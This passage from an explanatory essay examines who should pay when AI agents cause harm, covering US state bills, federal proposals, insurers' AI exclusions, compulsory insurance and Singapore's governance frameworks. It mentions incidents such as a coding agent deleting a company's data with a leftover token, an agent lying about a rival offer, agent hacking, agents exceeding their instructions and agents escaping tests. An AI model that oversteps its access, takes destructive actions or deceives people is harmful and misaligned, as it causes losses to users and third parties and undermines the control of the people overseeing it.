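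This would remove one obstacle to treating agents like employees, which is that an AI agent commits no legal wrong of its own. Under the bill, the court would also presume that the AI had a guilty state of mind if a person acting the same way would have had one, unless the developer shows otherwise. A car buyer could then sue the developer over an agent's lie about a rival offer, even if nobody at the dealership knew about the lie.

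Two exceptions make the bill less strict. A developer has a complete defence if its model met the standard of care that applies to people doing the same job. It is also not liable under the bill if the AI's conduct resulted from negligence by the user or by a company that modified the system. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic could point to the token left in a file or to the lack of a confirmation step in Cursor. If a jury found that either resulted from such negligence and led to the deletion, PocketOS could not use the bill against Anthropic.

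The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is similar but narrower. It covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, and it protects only people who were not using the model. Its exception for users is also broader, because the developer escapes strict liability if the user could reasonably have anticipated the AI's conduct. As more people learn that agents exceed their instructions, more users could anticipate such conduct, so the bill would protect fewer victims.

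Neither bill has become law. LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* shows no progress since the bill's introduction in February 2026. A Senate committee set aside an earlier version for further study in 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358*. The New York bill went back to a committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833*. Neither bill is on the law firm Steptoe's (2026) list of state AI laws enacted by 3 August 2026.

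The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that any state could adopt. It would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, including 100 or more deaths, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use contracts to limit this liability or pass it to their customers. Deployers and users would remain liable only under other laws. None of the known agent incidents comes close to these thresholds, so the bill would not have helped PocketOS or Hugging Face.

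SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, uses similar thresholds to limit liability instead. Munis reports that it would protect a developer from liability for 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly. The developer would also have to publish a safety plan. Anthropic opposed the bill, and Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible". Such protection would be especially hard to justify for the largest disasters, because their victims would lose the most. SB 3444 is also missing from Steptoe's list.

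### Proposals in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring federal product liability claims against developers and deployers, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. After the break-ins of 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed a bill that would make those who develop or operate agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

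A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A victim like Hugging Face could benefit. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* says that a proposal made by a House Democrat the same day is draft legislation.

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits, but experts warn that American law may not cover rogue agents. Relying on lawsuits makes sense only if victims can win them, so the White House also has a reason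 to support clearer liability rules.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Businesses usually buy several kinds of insurance: general liability for injuries to outsiders and damage to their property, professional liability for mistakes in paid work, and cyber insurance for hacking and lost data. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, warns that conventional policies were not designed for AI agents and that disputes may already be forming.

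In the PocketOS incident, the agent deleted the data with a valid token, so a cyber insurer could argue that no hack had occurred. A general liability insurer could say that lost data is not property damage. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) notes that cyber insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, and that agents have made that definition uncertain again.

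Many insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Some insurers go further. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several types of professional and management cover. It applies to anyone's use of AI, not only the customer's, so a company might have no cover when somebody else's agent caused the loss.

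*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that more insurers were preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked their policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

The wording of an exclusion can matter as much as its subject. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so even a loose causal connection is enough. If an AI system planned the bakery van's route and the driver then crashed while looking at a phone, an insurer might argue that the crash arose out of AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions and notes that AI is already present in nearly every area of commercial life.

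A smaller market offers cover designed for AI. In 2025 Armilla began selling insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. That could cover a reliable agent that deteriorated, but perhaps not one that had always had a small chance of deleting everything. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that has raised $10 million and plans to monitor all of a customer's agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

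Harbor's plan addresses a weakness in the confirmation-step example, where the insurer must know whether the step exists and works. The usual checks may not be enough. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply insurers with evidence about AI risks, says standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) also reports her view that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the spread of exclusions supports it.

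### Making insurance compulsory

Drivers in most countries must have liability insurance, mainly because many could not pay for the injuries they cause. Britain adapted this system for self-driving cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Under a similar rule for AI agents, victims would not have to work out whether the developer, application maker or deployer had made the mistake.

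In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The proposal, which never became law, would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. Weil would instead require developers to carry insurance and would increase the required cover as their models gain more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

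A duty to insure works only if somebody sells the insurance. If a state required $10 million of cover for every agent while insurers were excluding AI, small companies might have to stop using agents. Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one faulty update to a popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day, whereas car accidents mostly happen independently.

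The United States faced a comparable problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators buy private insurance, and the industry now shares the cost of larger accidents up to a limit. Weil opposes such a limit for AI because developers would have no financial reason to prevent harm above it. He is right about frontier developers, but a shared fund could make sense for ordinary deployers, whose agents are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Compulsory insurance should probably begin with agents that can make payments or delete other people's data, because their risks are easier to identify and price.

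### Singapore's division of responsibilities

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has focused on what each party should do before anything goes wrong. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) recommends dividing responsibility according to how much control each party has, as cloud companies and their customers already do for security. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar thinking to agents and recommends that organisations limit what an agent can access, decide which actions need a person's approval and agree with their suppliers on who does what. Both frameworks are voluntary.

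For a coding agent like the one at PocketOS, a division based on control might look like this:

| Party | What it controls | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model is trained and tested | Measure how often it oversteps and tell customers |
| Platform or application maker | The agent's tools and default settings | Require confirmation before irreversible commands |
| Deployer | The agent's access to data and systems | Remove unnecessary permissions and keep separate backups |
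| User | The task and day-to-day supervision | Give clear instructions and read requests for approval |

A list like this would make negligence cases easier, because a court could see which party had failed in its duties. But agreeing on duties by contract favours whoever writes the contract. PocketOS had little chance of changing its suppliers' terms, so a voluntary framework would not have protected it much.

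Dividing tasks also does not settle who pays when everyone has done their part and the agent still causes damage. The 2024 framework raises the possibility of no-fault insurance for such gaps, which would compensate victims without deciding who was to blame. Mukherjee and Chang likewise favour no-fault or strict liability schemes where nobody can separate the human causes of harm from the machine's. New Zealand has run a no-fault scheme for personal injuries since 1974. But careless companies may pay no more than careful ones under a no-fault scheme unless it adjusts their contributions.

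### Innovation, open models and careless users

The most common objection to strict liability is that it would slow useful innovation. Weil replies that developers and their customers would still go ahead when the benefits clearly exceeded the expected harm, and that society should want them to hesitate otherwise. This reply depends on developers being able to charge for most of the good they do. Herbosch's exception for wider social benefits shows why they sometimes cannot. If an AI system helps discover a drug that saves future patients, the developer may receive only a small part of the benefit but would have to pay for every mistake. Public subsidies are a better answer than leaving injured people uncompensated.

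Strict liability could also encourage safety testing in one respect, because a developer that has to pay whether or not it knew of a danger gains nothing by avoiding tests whose results might be used against it in court. Dangerous tests would become more expensive if agents escaped from them, but that would mainly be a reason to contain the agents properly.

Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. Weil points out that they would still be liable for harm to people in countries with stricter rules, but concedes that victims may struggle to collect if the developer has few assets in those countries. Compulsory insurance could help if a country required proof of cover before a company sells its agents there.

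The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical settings that determine how it works, so anyone can run or change it. The developer cannot recall the model afterwards and often earns nothing from its users. Strict liability might therefore end the free release of advanced models, which researchers and small companies depend on.

Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable when someone uses its open-weight model, even in modified form, to cause harm. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would limit this liability to reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. The time limit makes the risk easier to insure, but it is somewhat arbitrary, because a model that can help attack a power grid is still dangerous after five years. A more immediate problem is that the Rhode Island bill defines "developer" to include anyone who fine-tunes an existing model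 (trains it further on new data), so a hobbyist could face the same strict liability as a large company. New York's thresholds for cost and computing power avoid this problem.

Strict liability could also make users careless if they knew the developer would pay for their mistakes. Comparative fault deals with most of this problem when the user is the victim. When the victim is an outsider, the Rhode Island bill goes too far by removing the developer's strict liability whenever the user's negligence led to the harm. The outsider may then have a claim only against a user with no money. It would be fairer to make the developer compensate the outsider in full and then let it recover a share from the user, because the outsider had no say in how the user chose or supervised the agent.
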